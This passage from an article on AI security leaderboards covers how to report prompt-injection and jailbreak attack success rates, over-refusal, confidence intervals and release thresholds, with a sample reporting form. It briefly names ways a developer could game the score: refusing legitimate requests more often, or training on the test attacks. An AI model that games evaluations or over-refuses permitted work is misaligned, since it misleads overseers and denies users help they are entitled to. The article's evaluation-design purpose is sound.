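Results vary far more on the tracker's prompt-injection test, from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate on the chemical test is also 2.3%, but that test had a different goal, and the figure is for a single attempt, while Argon's is for 15. Someone who saw only the two 2.3% figures might think Argon and Sol are equally secure.

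Averaging the available results from all 17 benchmarks would also compare the models on different sets of tests, because the tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon.

Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the benchmarks and also makes Nemotron, one of the tested models. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control, and Nemotron's poor result gives no sign of favourable treatment. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the prompts are fair.

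### The case for one number

Most buyers won't read 17 benchmarks, and developers can choose whichever result makes them look best. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that fair comparison needs a shared measure, because AI companies have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor. A model can be much safer than its predecessor and still be the least safe on the market.

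A prominent score also gives developers a reason to improve. Kolter hopes that Gray Swan's results will start a "race to the top". But developers may improve the score without reducing the risk, for example by refusing legitimate requests more often or training on the attacks in the test. Publishing the over-refusal rate beside the score and changing some of the attacks regularly would make both tactics less rewarding.

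The strongest argument is that release decisions need clear limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urges OpenAI to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable and enforceable by outsiders. A company that sets a limit before testing can't easily explain away a bad result.

FAR.AI has published a minimum standard alongside its leaderboard, listing attacks that a leading model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". Failure shows that a model is vulnerable to public attacks that other developers already block. A more skilled attacker might still succeed against a model that passes.

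A company can set clear limits without a combined score. It can set several and require the system to meet all of them before release. For example, it could require attack success rates below 1% for chemical weapons and below 20% for phishing, and an over-refusal rate below 5%. This is as easy to enforce as one limit, and a good result on phishing can't make up for a bad one on chemical weapons. The company should also apply each limit to the top of the confidence interval. If an attack succeeds in 2 of 100 test cases, the 95% interval extends to about 7%.

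Single scores are also risky when they measure a change instead of a level. The Resilience Gap, a metric from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how much a system's safety rating worsens under attack. None of the 39 models MLCommons tested did as well under attack as in ordinary use. The gap helps a developer see how much an attack matters, but it is ten points both for a system that falls from 99% safe replies to 89% and for one that falls from 70% to 60%.

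### A short reporting form

A report can fit on one page and still contain most of what readers need. This example describes an invented system:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and system | 3–7 November 2026; hosted model with the default filters on inputs and outputs |
| Threat model | A stranger with a free account who sees only the final replies and wants help with chemical weapons or phishing |
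| Attack list | Ten published jailbreaks and one search program that adapts to this system |
| Success at several budgets | Search program: 1% in one try, 6% in ten, 18% in 100 |
| Worst case with interval | 18% (36 of 200 requests, 95% interval 13–23%), from the search program at 100 tries |
| Cost | About $10 in fees per successful request |
| Results by harm | Chemical: 4 of 100 requests; phishing: 32 of 100. A chemist found nothing beyond textbook facts in the four chemical answers |
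| Over-refusal | 21 of 300 legitimate requests on the same subjects (7%) |

The headline figure of 18% is misleading on its own, because nearly all the successful attacks involve phishing and the few chemical answers gave little help. Under the limits suggested above, the system would still fail on all three counts, since the company's chemical limit applies to the success rate, not severity. The company might reasonably rewrite that limit before the next test, but it shouldn't do so to pass this one.

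The cost covers only what the provider charges. If finding the attack also took a week of expert work, the testers should say so. If a developer wants to show that a filter helps, the form needs another row with results for the same model without the filter.

### Matching the score to the decision

The right headline depends on what the reader has to decide, and each headline needs other figures beside it:

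| Decision | Headline score | Figures to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chatbot that will face mostly casual misuse | Average attack success rate, weighted by how common each attack is | Over-refusal; the worst result for any kind of harm |
| Choosing an assistant that reads outside material | Success rate within a fixed number of prompt injections | What the assistant can do without approval; results at larger budgets |
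| Releasing a hosted model | Worst-case score for the most serious harm, using the top of its interval | Success at several budgets; results of adaptive attacks; over-refusal; expected successes per year |
| Releasing a model for download | Dangerous ability with the safeguards removed | Cost of removing them; what comparable public models can already do |
| Comparing two defences | Difference in success rate on the same underlying model, attack by attack | Undefended baseline; over-refusal; any rank reversals |
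| Deciding which jailbreak to fix first | Severity rating of the jailbreak | The separate component scores; the date of the baseline |
| Monitoring the whole market for weapons risk | Lowest cost to break any sufficiently capable model | Cost for each model and kind of harm; narrow jailbreaks; open-weight models |
| Tracking one system over time | Success rate on a fixed set of attacks | Success rate on new attacks; changes to the judge, filters or settings |
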